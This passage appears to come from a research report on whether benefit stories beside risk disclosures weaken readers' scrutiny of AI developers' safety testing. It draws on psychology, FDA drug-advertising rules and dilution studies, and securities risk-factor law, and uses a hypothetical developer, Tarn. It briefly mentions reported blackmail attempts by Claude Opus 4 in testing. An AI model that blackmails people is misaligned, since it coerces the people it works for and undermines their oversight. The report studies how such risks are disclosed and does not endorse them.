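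The weight w is the share of the rating that comes from feeling. Say that the reader assesses the evidence at 80 in the strong version of the note, where outside testers repeated the 200 attempts, and at 30 in the original. If F is 55 and w is 0.4, the ratings are:

strong practice: 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 80 = 70

weak practice: 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 30 = 40

If the drug sentence raises F to 80, the ratings become 80 and 50, which is the level shift from the earlier illustration. The gap would stay at 30 however much the reader came to like Tarn, because it equals (1 − w) × 50, which doesn't depend on F. To reduce scrutiny, the sentence would have to raise w. With F at 77 and w at 0.68, for example, the ratings are 78 and 62, and the gap falls to 16.

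To conclude that benefit stories dull scrutiny, researchers would need to show that the stories create warm feelings and also that they lead readers to rely more on feeling and less on the test results. Time pressure seems to cause this shift, but benefit stories don't create time pressure. Good moods may also cause it. In the American half of the replication, risk and benefit ratings were more closely linked among people who reported pleasant feelings. But Efendic and colleagues measured these moods without creating them, so the finding is weak evidence that a cheerful launch video would have the same effect.

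### Good aims and good products

The halo effect is the tendency to let an overall impression of a person or thing influence judgments of its particular qualities. Finucane and colleagues compared their results to it. For AI developers, the effect matters most when it starts with a company's aims. Readers who believe a company wants to cure diseases may conclude that it is also good at testing its models.

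Chernev and Blair (2015), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, tested a similar inference with wine. They gave 56 people on an executive course the same red wine and a card about the winery. On half of the cards, they added that the winery gave 10% of its sales revenue to the American Heart Association. People who read about the donations gave the taste an average rating of 5.07 out of 9, compared with 4.36 for the others. Reading about the donations clearly raised ratings among people who knew little about wine, but made essentially no difference among those who knew a lot.

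The wine experiment is fairly weak evidence by itself. The main effect and the difference between novices and experts were each less than twice their standard errors, so neither was significant on the usual two-sided test. Chernev and Blair found similar halo effects for a hair-loss treatment and a tooth whitener, in larger samples.

If the halo does depend on expertise, it is likely to affect judgments of safety practice, because hardly any readers of a launch post know what a good test for chemical weapons looks like. Kellogg Insight (2015) reported that Chernev gave companies similar advice, saying that good works can help most with products whose value is uncertain. Anthropic's legal form and its trust with no financial stake might create a halo for the same reason, perhaps even among investors. Both are facts about the company's aims and governance, but some readers may treat them as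 facts about its testing.

Tarn's drug story differs from a donation to a heart charity in that it describes what the product itself can do, whereas the donation has nothing to do with wine. Readers could take the drug story as a sign of scientific skill as well as good intentions. Skill in chemistry is some evidence that a company could run a competent chemical test, but not that it did.

Chernev and Blair did not vary the quality of what people judged. Everybody drank the same wine and, in the later experiments, looked at the same pictures. The donation may have raised ratings of good and bad wine equally (a level shift) or raised ratings of bad wine more (a loss of sensitivity). Experts resisted the halo effect, apparently because they relied on differences they could taste, which gives some support to a loss of sensitivity among novices. A direct test would need a good and a bad wine,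 each judged with and without the donation.

### What comes first and what is vivid

Developers often put good news first, as Anthropic did in its launch post for Claude Opus 4.

Psychologists have found that either the first or the last information people receive can have more influence on their judgment. In 1946, Solomon Asch reported that people thought better of someone described as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious than of someone described by the same words in reverse order. The first word seems to have affected how people interpreted the rest. If readers judge companies the same way, Tarn benefits from mentioning the drugs before the toxic gas.

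Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1992 that the final judgment depends partly on when people make up their minds. In their account, news changes an opinion more when the opinion has further to move in that direction. Suppose a reader's opinion starts at 50 out of 100, moves halfway to 100 on good news and moves halfway to 0 on bad news. Hearing the benefits and then the risks takes the opinion up to 75 and then down to 37.5, while the reverse order takes it down to 25 and then up to 62.5. The second item has more effect because the first has already moved the opinion in the opposite direction, leaving it further to move back.

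Someone who forms an opinion from a launch post and opens the system card a week later is revising that opinion in steps, so the benefit story might make the card more shocking. Tarn's three sentences can be read in ten seconds, and a person who reads them that quickly probably makes a single judgment at the end. Asch's result is a better guide to that kind of judgment.

Many readers will never reach test results that come after a benefit story. Suppose a long opening about benefits causes 30 of every 100 readers to stop before the results, and those 30 rate careful and careless developers the same. The average gap between the two ratings would fall from 30 points to 21, even if every remaining reader judged as carefully as before. A long opening could also produce the dilution effect, in which minor information makes readers give less weight to strong information beside it.

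Vivid material may hold attention better than dry material, and a cure for Alzheimer's is easier to picture than a failure rate. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to use humour. The typical choice had an average correlation with persuasion of about 0.10. This roughly means that if half of all readers agreed with a message overall, about 55 in 100 would agree after reading the better version and 45 in 100 after the worse one. Vivid messages were more persuasive than dull ones, with an average correlation of 0.15, so vividness matters slightly more than most choices.

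O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall. For vividness, that range is −0.17 to 0.44, so in some settings the less vivid version would be more persuasive. They found no reliable difference between statistics and stories as evidence. Tarn's "7 of 200" may therefore be as persuasive as the patients with rare diseases, at least to people who read it. Risks can be vivid too, as the headlines about Claude Opus 4's blackmail attempts showed.

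### When bad news outweighs good

Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad information more weight than good. The replication by Efendic and colleagues offers some support for it. The high-risk texts lowered perceived benefits by 1.01 points, while the high-benefit texts lowered perceived risks by only 0.62. Efendic and colleagues suggest that risks may be better at provoking feelings, and they warn people who communicate about new technologies that risk information may outweigh information about benefits.

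The more detailed analysis is less clear. Overall, the two ratings were more closely linked when the texts concerned risk than when they concerned benefit, but mostly because the low-benefit texts did not affect perceived risk. Among people who read that risk or benefit was high, there was no reliable difference between the risk and benefit groups in how closely the ratings were linked.

Studies of persuasion also give little sign that negative messages generally persuade people more than positive ones. In the figures that O'Keefe and Hoeken collected, the average difference between positive and negative political advertising was −0.01 across 27 studies with about 29,000 people. Messages about what people stand to gain did about as well as messages about what they stand to lose, with a difference of 0.016 across 165 studies. These studies measured whether people came to agree with a message,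 which isn't quite the same as how much weight they gave to each fact in it. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a failed safety test will always outweigh a promised cure.

If negativity bias applies, a benefit story should raise ratings less beside a risk disclosure than it does alone. This would limit the level shift without necessarily improving scrutiny. The strong version of Tarn's note contains more bad news than the original, because it reports the 7 bad answers and one more from the retest. A reader who reacted to every bad answer and ignored what Tarn did about it could rate the strong version lower than the original, and would think better of a company that had run no tests than of Tarn in either case.

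### Noticing the sales pitch

Chernev and Blair found that thinking about a company's self-interest can remove the halo. In the hair-loss experiment, 236 people answered a question about companies that give to charity, then looked at before-and-after photographs of a man's scalp. The question was about giving for moral reasons for some people and giving for publicity for others. Among people who had thought about moral reasons, those who learned that the company gave 20% of its revenue to medical charities saw more hair growth (5.08 out of 7, against 4.70 for the rest). The donations made no reliable difference among people who had thought about publicity.

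A third experiment, with 194 people, came closer to the situation of an AI developer. It concerned a tooth whitener whose maker gave money to UNICEF, the UN children's charity. Learning about the donations improved people's opinion of how well the product worked when the information came from an independent news organisation, but not when it came from the company's own advertisement.

Launch posts, prospectuses and investor videos all come from the company, so this evidence suggests that their halo effect should be weaker. Amodei had a similar worry when he wrote that companies praising AI's benefits can seem like propagandists. A news story that repeats the same forecast might restore the effect, because the outlet isn't selling the product. The effect should also weaken less if the company's good intentions seem sincere or seem to require sacrifice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust,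 for example, might persuade some readers that profit isn't the company's only motive.

People who are warned that someone will try to persuade them don't always resist. Wood and Quinn (2003) combined earlier research on such warnings in *Forewarned and forearmed*. A warning can lead people to defend their existing opinions. But people who expect a very persuasive message may move towards it in advance, because giving in later would hurt their self-esteem. Others may adopt a moderate view to seem open-minded. A sceptical headline about a developer's motives could therefore affect readers less than its writer expects.

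How discounting affects sensitivity depends on what readers discount. A reader who ignored only the company's own claims would still count the outside testers' retest in the strong version of Tarn's note and would give little credit for the untested filter in the original, which should widen the gap between ratings of the two versions. But a reader who decided the whole document was marketing would ignore the retest too, and would rate careful and careless companies equally badly.

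### Admitting a drawback

A launch post that reports a failed test is a two-sided message, because it includes a point against using the product. A two-sided message is called refutational if it answers the objection and nonrefutational if it only mentions it.

O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, summarises his earlier meta-analysis, which compared messages that refuted or merely mentioned objections with messages that left them out. Refuting objections made messages slightly more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Merely mentioning them made messages slightly less persuasive, with an average correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies. When O'Keefe and Hoeken later combined all 107 studies, the average was −0.002 because these two small effects nearly cancelled out. A new study of a two-sided message could plausibly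 find a correlation anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27.

Advertising researchers have found clearer gains in credibility. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Martin Eisend concluded that two-sided advertisements made the source seem more credible, provoked fewer negative thoughts, and improved attitudes to the brand and intentions to buy. Some of these effects may be overestimated, because studies with positive results are more likely to be published. After correcting for bias in advertising research, Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) estimated that advertising was less effective overall than earlier estimates had suggested.

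O'Keefe's small effects and Eisend's gains in credibility are compatible because an admitted drawback can make people trust the speaker more while also giving them a reason to say no. The balance probably depends on how serious the drawback is, and instructions for a toxic gas are more serious than the minor faults advertisers usually admit. Earlier research also suggests that answering the objection matters more when the fault concerns something important to the buyer.

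Another, more awkward mismatch is that most of these experiments added a drawback to a favourable message, while an experiment on pairing would add a benefit story to a risk disclosure. If readers take the document as an argument for buying Tarn 2, the drug sentence just strengthens that argument. If they take it as a warning about AI, the drug sentence is a concession to the other side and might make the warning more believable. Readers could take Anthropic's founders' letter either way.

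### How candour could reduce checking

Tarn's original note mentions a drawback, that the model failed a test, and appears to answer it by saying that the company added a filter. We can't tell from O'Keefe's average for refutations whether an unsupported answer does as well as a tested one. The difference matters for scrutiny because the original note and its strong version both contain an answer, but only the strong version contains evidence that the answer works.

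One benefit of admitting the failure is that readers who trust Tarn for it have good reason to believe the figure of 7 in 200, and may become more worried about the model. But the same trust may also lead them to believe that the filter works, although Tarn has given no evidence that it does. In Priester and Petty's experiment, people similarly checked a trusted speaker's arguments less.

The earlier formula shows how this could weaken scrutiny even if the reader has no warm feeling about cures. Suppose F stays at 55 and w at 0.4. Because the reader assumes the filter works, trust raises their assessment of the original note's evidence from 30 to 50 despite the missing retest, while their assessment of the strong version's evidence stays at 80. The ratings are then 52 for the original note and 70 for the strong version, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 to 18.

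Readers may not be very sensitive to the strength of an argument. Across 13 studies in O'Keefe and Hoeken's collection, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by an average of only 0.19. The advantage is larger among attentive readers, so candour should do the least harm among people who have their own reasons to check. A document that gave other readers a reason to check might offset some of the effect.

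Admitting a risk can produce this effect on its own, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to a benefit story. The benefit story may add a reason to like the company making the admission. The table lists the predicted effects of adding a benefit story to a risk disclosure, except for the last row, which covers the disclosure itself. These predictions are inferences from other subjects, and the ones about sensitivity are less certain than the rest.

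| Mechanism | Predicted level shift | Predicted change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Affect heuristic | Up | Down only if readers rely more on feeling |
| Halo effect | Up, especially among non-experts | Probably down among non-experts |
| Order and vividness | Up or down, depending on when readers judge | Down if fewer readers reach the test results |
| Negativity bias | Smaller rise than from benefits alone | Unclear |
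| Discounting of sales motives | Little change, or down | Up if readers look for outside evidence; down if they dismiss everything |
| Candour about risk | Up if the company answers the drawback; slightly down if it only mentions it | Down if trust replaces checking |

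## What has drug advertising shown about stating benefits and risks together?

Companies that advertise prescription drugs in the United States have had to present risks alongside benefits since the 1960s, so regulators and psychologists have had decades to study how people interpret the combination. They have mostly measured how dangerous people think a drug is and how many of its side effects they remember. They have rarely asked how carefully people think the manufacturer tested the drug, which would be most similar to judging an AI developer's safety practice.

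### Fair balance and the major statement

A 1962 law requires drug advertisements to include information about side effects as well as effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, also expects a fair balance between the two, though not necessarily equal time. The agency's first regulations, from 1963, required companies to give risks the same relative prominence as effectiveness, taking typography, layout and contrast into account, according to FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023). The agency also considers where the risks appear and how the company frames them. A commercial could spend half its length on side effects and still be unbalanced if the narrator rushed through them.

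A television or radio advertisement that names a drug and its use must state the major side effects and the main reasons not to take it. On television, a narrator typically reads this "major statement" while actors enjoy a picnic or walk a dog. Print advertisements must include a fuller summary that generally covers every risk in the drug's approved labelling. Broadcast advertisers can leave that summary out if they make "adequate provision" for people to find the labelling elsewhere. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, traces this option to 1969. It became practical in 1997, when the FDA explained that companies could refer viewers to a website, a phone number, a print advertisement and their doctors. Companies spent $4.58 billion on television drug advertising in 2020.

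In 2007, Congress added that companies must present the major statement in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". The FDA took until November 2023 to finish the rule defining those words, and companies had another year to comply. The rule has five standards:

- The narrator uses language that consumers readily understand.
- The speech is at least as easy to follow as in the rest of the advertisement, in volume, articulation and pace.
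- On television, the key phrases or the full statement appear on screen as the narrator speaks.
- Viewers can read that text easily, given its size, style, position and background.
- No sounds or images are likely to interfere with understanding of the risks.

The rule doesn't change which risks companies must mention. One commenter wanted the FDA to keep the major statement out of the middle of the advertisement, where benefits surround it and viewers are least likely to remember it. The FDA declined because it already considers placement when it assesses fair balance. Another commenter proposed judging the major statement by the impression the whole advertisement leaves. The FDA rejected this too, because a company could then make up for a badly presented risk statement with material elsewhere in the advertisement.

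The FDA estimated that the rule would cost about $31 million a year, but it described the benefits only in words, without estimating how many more viewers would understand the risks.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

On 9 September 2025, President Trump (2025), in *Memorandum on Addressing Misleading Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements*, told the health secretary to increase the amount of risk information that companies must provide in drug advertisements. The same day, FDA announced that it was sending thousands of letters warning companies to remove misleading advertisements and about 100 cease-and-desist letters. It also announced a plan to end the adequate provision option, which it calls a loophole.

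The agency has continued to send letters about drug promotion. *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count of 296 by the end of September 2026 from the Video Advertising Bureau, which represents television companies. Of the 212 formal warning letters, 201 concerned drug brands' websites. Only 52 letters of any kind named television advertisements.

The new rule has moved more slowly. In July 2026, the administration set a December target for publishing a proposal, which would then be open to public comment. In mid-November, Zywicki (2026), who opposes the rule, wrote in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* that it was still in its early stages. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* notes that agencies often miss such targets, sometimes by years. For now, television advertisers can state only the major risks, following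 the 2023 standards, and send viewers elsewhere for the rest.

Without that option, a commercial would have to include the full summary. The lawyers Levy and Wasserstein (2026) write in *Coming Soon* that this could make commercials too long for companies to afford, which would effectively ban them. In July 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen asked the FDA for an outright ban, arguing that better rules and stricter enforcement could not fix the harms (Worst Pills, Best Pills, *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*).

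The FDA used to lean towards shorter lists of risks. Its 2015 guidance on print advertisements favoured a summary of the most important risks, according to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026). *DTC Drug Ads* (Mezher, 2017) reported that the agency was considering letting broadcast advertisers mention only severe, serious or actionable risks, along with a notice that the drug had others. The agency's research had indicated that people may remember and understand a drug's risks less well when the list of side effects is long.

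### How minor side effects dilute serious ones

A long list of risks may also make a drug seem safer. The dilution effect was already known from other judgments. Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* describes an experiment by the psychologist Henry Zukier about two students, Tim and Tom, who each study for 31 hours a week. People learned nothing else about Tim, but they were also told that Tom has a brother and two sisters, visits his grandparents every three months and plays pool. They predicted a higher grade average for Tim, although Tom's family and hobbies have no obvious bearing on his grades.

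The usual explanation is that people average the information they receive when they should add it up or ignore the irrelevant parts. For example, a patient might score a drug's two serious side effects at 9 and 8 out of 10 for severity, an average of 8.5. If the advertisement also mentions a dry mouth and a headache, scored at 2 and 1, the average falls to 5, though the total rises from 17 to 20. A patient who averages the scores would therefore think the drug milder after learning of two more side effects.

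Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, looked for this effect in six experiments with 3,059 people in the United States. In the first, 804 people listened to a real commercial for Cymbalta, a drug for depression. Half heard the full 78-second commercial, and half heard a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects (nausea, dry mouth and constipation). Both groups then rated how serious and how harmful the drug's side effects were, on scales from 1 to 7. The average was 5.43 for the full commercial and 5.62 for the shorter one, so mentioning the minor side effects made the drug's side effects seem slightly less severe overall.

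The next experiment used a print advertisement for Lunesta, a sleeping pill. All 400 participants read about two serious side effects, uncontrollable shaking of a body part and problems with attention. The half who also read about dry mouth and headache rated the side effects as less severe than the other half did. Sivanathan and Kakkar found the same pattern with Abilify, Concerta and an invented sleeping pill called Xylopinol. They presented Abilify in a drug facts box, a one-page summary of benefits and harms. The sixth experiment, in a supplement to the paper, had another 400 participants.

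| Drug and material | People | All side effects | Serious ones only | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 804 | 5.43 | 5.62 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.09 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, drug facts box | 399 | 5.33 | 5.74 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advertising text | 452 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol, short description | 400 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.33 |

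The last column gives the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. The average across the six experiments was 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.37), which is a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who had read only about serious side effects would give the higher severity rating about 58 times in 100.

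### Is dilution a mistake?

Someone asked how serious a drug's side effects are might reasonably describe a typical one. Averaging is the right way to answer that question, and adding dry mouth to the list should lower the answer. But Sivanathan and Kakkar also asked most participants about the overall risk of using the drug, and those ratings fell too. In the Concerta experiment, people who read the full list even thought the drug safer to take. These answers are harder to defend, because extra side effects can't make a drug safer.

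Readers may have been inferring how common the side effects were. The lists in the Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol experiments do not seem to have been designed to show how often each side effect occurs. A company that mentions headaches is evidently listing everything, so a reader might guess that the liver damage on the same list is rare. A list of only serious side effects might suggest that they are common. This would be a fairly sensible way to read an advertisement, and it would produce the same ratings as averaging.

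Inattention is a less likely explanation, because people who heard the full Cymbalta commercial remembered more of its serious side effects than the others did (3.18 against 2.78). The order of the list doesn't seem to explain the effect either. In a separate test with 200 people, ratings were about the same whether the minor side effects came before or after the serious ones.

The memory results are the closest these experiments come to measuring sensitivity. Among people who heard the shorter Cymbalta commercial, those who remembered more of the serious side effects rated the drug's side effects as more severe. This relationship nearly disappeared among people who heard the full commercial (a slope of 0.05, compared with 0.48). Hearing about minor side effects as well seems to have weakened the link between what people knew and how worried they were. The evidence is only suggestive, since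 the researchers didn't control how much each person remembered.

Averaging predicts this loss of sensitivity. A second drug might have serious side effects that score 5 and 4. The two drugs average 8.5 and 4.5 when only the serious effects are listed, a gap of 4. Adding the dry mouth and headache to both lists lowers the averages to 5 and 3, so a patient comparing the two advertisements would see a gap of only 2 between the dangerous drug and the milder one. Sivanathan and Kakkar didn't test this, because each experiment used only one drug.

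Sivanathan and Kakkar also measured how attractive people found the drug by asking how likely they would be to buy it, how effective they thought it was and what it should cost. The longer list had no significant direct effect on attractiveness for Cymbalta, Lunesta or Xylopinol. They did find an indirect effect: the longer list lowered severity ratings, and people who gave lower severity ratings tended to find the drug more attractive. But liking a drug may instead lead people to play down its side effects. This evidence is weaker than the article in Scientific American suggests when it reports that the longer list led people to prefer the drug and made them willing to pay more.

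### The red-text remedy

In the Xylopinol experiment, a third group, of 204 people, read the full list with the four serious side effects in large, bold red type and the two minor ones in ordinary black. Their average severity rating was 5.84, almost the same as the 5.85 from people who read only the serious effects. So it seems that companies could list every side effect and still avoid dilution.

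The recovery seems too complete for averaging alone to explain. If the red type made people give each serious effect three times the weight of a minor one, the average in the earlier example would rise from 5 to 6.75, well below 8.5. It would return to 8.5 only if people ignored the minor effects altogether. The red type may have alarmed people as well as drawn their attention to the serious effects. A group that read only the serious effects, in red, would have helped separate these explanations, but the experiment had none. The samples were also too small to rule out a partial recovery.

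Xylopinol's description was also only a few lines long, with no smiling actors and hardly any mention of benefits. Red type might stand out less in a busy advertisement, or in a system card that already uses colour for charts.

### Cheerful pictures, music and text

Television drug ads usually keep showing people enjoying life while a narrator lists the side effects. According to the affect heuristic, these images should make the drug seem safer, and they might also distract viewers from the narrator.

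The FDA tested distraction in an experiment published in 2012. It varied whether key phrases from the risk statement appeared on screen, how positive the images were, and whether the images were consistent with the spoken risks. People understood the risks better when they could read and hear them at the same time. Neither the positive images nor the inconsistent ones reliably reduced understanding. Some commenters cited the study in support of the 2023 rule, while others objected that the study was poorly designed or didn't support the rule. The FDA replied that its standards also rested on a much larger body of attention research, including studies of scene changes and music.

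According to the FDA, later research also supports the view that people understand and remember more when information is both spoken and shown as text, without distractions. A happy scene could therefore still reduce understanding and recall if it distracted viewers from the narrator, even though the images in the FDA's own experiment did not reliably do so.

The null results concern viewers' understanding, so they don't rule out the effect on perceived risk that the affect heuristic predicts. A viewer who understood every word might still think the drug safer because the pictures were pleasant.

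There is less evidence about music, which the FDA's experiment didn't vary. In 2020, the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International petitioned the FDA to ban background music during the risk statement, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. The 2023 rule bars music only if it is likely to interfere with understanding. It seems to allow a cheerful tune that makes a drug feel safer but leaves every word audible, as well as pleasant pictures that don't distract viewers from the narrator.

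### Do the benefits make people miss the risks?

Drug companies have good commercial reason to present their products well, but the FDA argues in the 2023 rule that they lack a similar reason to explain the drawbacks clearly. People may therefore learn more about a drug's benefits than its risks from an advertisement.

Even if they do, the benefits may not be the cause. Side effects have unfamiliar names and come in long lists, so people might remember them just as badly from an advertisement that mentioned no benefits. To find out, researchers would need to show some people the same major statement without the benefits. Sivanathan and Kakkar's experiments offer only a rough comparison. Minor side effects diluted serious ones about as much in the bare description of Xylopinol as in the advertisements full of benefits, so dilution evidently doesn't depend on a benefit story.

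An analysis cited by the FDA found that television drug advertisements from 2016 were much like those from 2004, although the fair balance requirement was in force throughout. They still relied on emotional appeals and gave more attention to benefits than to health information.

### How much carries over to AI developers?

An AI developer's launch post is often like a drug commercial that tells viewers where to find full risk information (adequate provision) but omits the main risks (the major statement). Anthropic's post on Claude Opus 4 included one sentence on safety and left the blackmail result to the system card. Under rules like those for drugs, the company would have had to state the model's main dangers in the post, in language customers could understand, before sending them elsewhere for the details.

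The dilution experiments apply most directly to the way developers list risks. If Tarn added to its note that Tarn 2 sometimes repeats itself and makes mistakes in its references, readers who average the risks would find the model less dangerous than if they had read only about the toxic gas. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 could have the same effect, because it covered flattery and false statements as well as biological misuse. A thorough system card might therefore worry people less than a short one, even if every extra fault in it is real. Listing minor faults could also improve readers' opinion of Tarn's testing, since it suggests that somebody looked for them, but none of the drug experiments measured that.

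A real benefit, unlike a minor risk, should improve a reader's overall opinion. Suppose a reader scores Tarn 2's dangers at −9 and −8 and its drug molecules at +8. Including the benefit raises the overall opinion from −17 to −9 if the reader adds scores, and from −8.5 to −3 if the reader averages them. A better overall opinion of Tarn 2 is therefore not evidence of dilution, or of any mistake.

As evidence of safety practice, the drug molecules are more like Tom's games of pool. They have little bearing on whether Tarn repeated its test, but a reader might average them in anyway. Without the drug sentence, a reader might score the evidence of safety practice at 80 for the version of the note with the outside retest and 30 for the original. If the reader then counts the drug sentence as one more item of equal weight and scores it at 60, the ratings become 70 and 45, and the gap halves from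 50 to 25. The gap would halve whatever score the reader gave the drug sentence. Averaging is one way a benefit story could lead readers to rely less on the test results, which a warm feeling about the company would not do by itself. Sivanathan and Kakkar's results don't confirm this, since both groups in each experiment received the same information about benefits.

Drug advertising also concerns a more personal decision. Patients who take Cymbalta get both its benefits and its side effects, and they need a doctor's prescription. With Tarn 2, people with rare diseases may benefit, but anyone could be a victim of the gas, and most of those affected have no say.

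Perhaps the most important difference is in what regulators know. Drug companies measure side effects in clinical trials, and the FDA reviews the evidence and approves the labelling before sale. When the agency judges whether an advertisement is balanced, it can therefore compare the advertisement with a list of known risks. Companies must also keep their advertised benefits within the uses the agency has approved, so they couldn't promise the end of Alzheimer's within a decade. Research that the FDA cites suggests that some consumers trust this system too much, wrongly believing that companies can't advertise drugs with serious side effects.

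For many AI risks, no such list exists. US developers release models without an equivalent approval, and they decide which dangers to test for and how thoroughly. Tarn's figure of 7 bad answers in 200 comes from a test, but nobody outside the company can tell which other tests it skipped. A fair balance rule for AI could make Tarn print that figure as prominently as its claims about medicine. But a developer that had never tested for toxic gas would have no figure to print, and could comply with a shorter and less worrying statement.

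## How do investors read risk warnings beside a promising business story?

A company that sells shares writes its own list of risks, in the same document that explains how it expects to grow. No regulator has a list of known side effects to compare it with. Readers hope to make money, which gives them a reason to believe the growth story. Accounting researchers have tested how such readers respond to warnings, but they have mostly measured what people would pay for a share, not how carefully people think a company tests its products.

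### Why companies list so many risks

US companies must discuss the material factors that make an investment in them speculative or risky. A factor is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, extended this duty to annual reports in 2005, according to *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law* (Badawi and Baker, 2026).

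Companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a forecast that turned out wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements". A promise of rapid growth is therefore legally safer when the company also lists reasons the growth may not happen. The law firm Katten points out in a June 2026 review of recent cases that the law excludes statements made in an initial public offering. A company in Anthropic's position last month would have had to rely on "bespeaks caution", a similar doctrine that judges developed.

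Companies going public face a greater legal risk because investors can sue over a prospectus without showing that the company meant to deceive them or that they relied on what it said. Investors who sue over an annual report must show both.

Courts don't accept a warning so general that it would fit any company. In April 2026, a New York court dismissed a case against the database company MongoDB because the company had warned specifically that customers might use its main product less than expected. In February 2026, the same court let a case proceed against Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Hesai had warned that its profit margins would fall as it sold more of its cheaper sensors, but it hadn't said how much lower the margins on those sensors were. Investors also sue companies for presenting something as a possibility when it has already happened. They accused the exercise company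 Peloton of warning that it might end up with too much inventory when its warehouses were already full, and in 2025 an appeals court let their claim proceed.

If Tarn goes public, it would be unwise to write that Tarn 2 "could" give dangerous instructions, because the model did so in 7 of 200 attempts. Tarn therefore has a legal reason to admit the failed test, but much less reason to say how well the new filter works. Almost nothing that happens later could disprove a warning that its safeguards may fail, but a plaintiff can check a claim that outside testers got one bad answer in 200 attempts with the filter on. So a careful company that reports its good result takes a legal risk that a careless one can avoid by printing only the vague warning.

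Badawi and Baker found evidence of this trade-off. They trained a language model to sort sentences into facts and opinions, counting sentences with "may" or "could" as opinions, and applied it to 17,276 annual reports from 2007 to 2021. Companies that put more facts into their risk factors tended to see their share prices rise over the following weeks, but they also became more likely to face a lawsuit in the following years. Companies therefore have some reason to state facts. Opinions also carry some legal risk. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2015, a company that writes "we believe our safeguards are strong" in a prospectus may be liable if it leaves out important facts about how it reached that belief.

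Companies can have good reasons to keep risk warnings vague. In a 2024 case about the software company SolarWinds, the court noted that very detailed warnings can help attackers. An AI developer could make the same argument against detailing how people get around its filters.

Official pressure to disclose can also make warnings less informative. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that companies that warned of cyberattacks were more likely to suffer one later. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warning whether or not they were especially exposed.

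### Do investors use the section?

Studies of share prices suggest that some investors read risk factors. In 2013, Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu reported that when companies added to their risk disclosures, their share prices became more volatile and trading increased, as if investors saw the companies as riskier. John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that companies varied in how much risk they disclosed and that the market responded to the differences. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu used an algorithm to measure how specific the warnings were. Badawi and Baker report that more precise warnings went with better returns in that study.

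A fairly small number of professional traders can move a share price, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary investors. The SEC has tried to help them by requiring a two-page summary when risk factors run to more than 15 pages. In an experiment with 100 retail investors, described in the American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots*, such a summary did not change their judgments.

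The market studies also concern how much risk a company faces. A company that faces a large risk and controls it well might write the same warnings as one that controls it badly, and prices would respond to the risk in both cases.

### Generic and specific warnings

*The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors' judgments* (2021) reports an experiment on how the wording of a risk warning affects individual readers. In it, 170 people read about HiddenEscapes, an invented online travel company that warned of strong competition. The generic warning mentioned other online travel agencies, some with more money to spend on their brands. The specific warning named two of these rivals and added that a competitor had started to advertise on television. Some participants first read a short article about intense competition among online travel agencies.

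People who read the specific warning considered competition a more serious risk (8.35 out of 11, against 7.73 for the generic warning). They were also less likely to invest, but only if they had read the article. The article's apparent effect may be partly an artefact of who was excluded. The researchers dropped 25 people who had read the article but didn't mention competition when asked what it was about. They had no such check for people who hadn't read it, so the comparison is between attentive participants in one group and all participants in the other.

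Both groups found the managers about equally credible until they learned that HiddenEscapes had lost a lot of market share. Participants who had read the generic warning were more surprised by the loss (4.24 out of 11, against 3.15 for the others), and their rating of the managers' credibility fell further (by 0.78 points, against 0.26). If people read AI developers' documents the same way, a developer that writes vaguely about its safeguards will lose credibility for being vague only after an accident, when it is too late for scrutiny to prevent it.

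The effect of specific details may depend on what they describe. In *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, Yoo and Tan (2025) ran experiments on warnings that focused on either the causes or the consequences of a risk, with or without names and figures. Names and figures made investors more willing to invest when the warning was about causes, and less willing when it was about consequences. Yoo and Tan propose that details about causes make a risk feel knowable, as if a well-informed person could see it coming, while details about consequences weaken that feeling.

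Tarn might warn of a specific cause, such as a filter that checks text in only two languages, or a specific consequence, such as a gas attack that could kill 300 people. If Yoo and Tan are right, the warning about languages could reassure investors even though it describes a gap in the filter.

This is hard to reconcile with the travel experiment. The rivals' names and the television advertising were details about causes, yet they made people less willing to invest. Perhaps they mainly made the competition easier to picture. Participants did find the specific warning more vivid, and the more vivid they found it, the more serious they thought the risk. Whatever the explanation, a regulator who only asks companies to be more specific can't be sure whether readers will become more or less willing to invest.

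### The same oversight in more words

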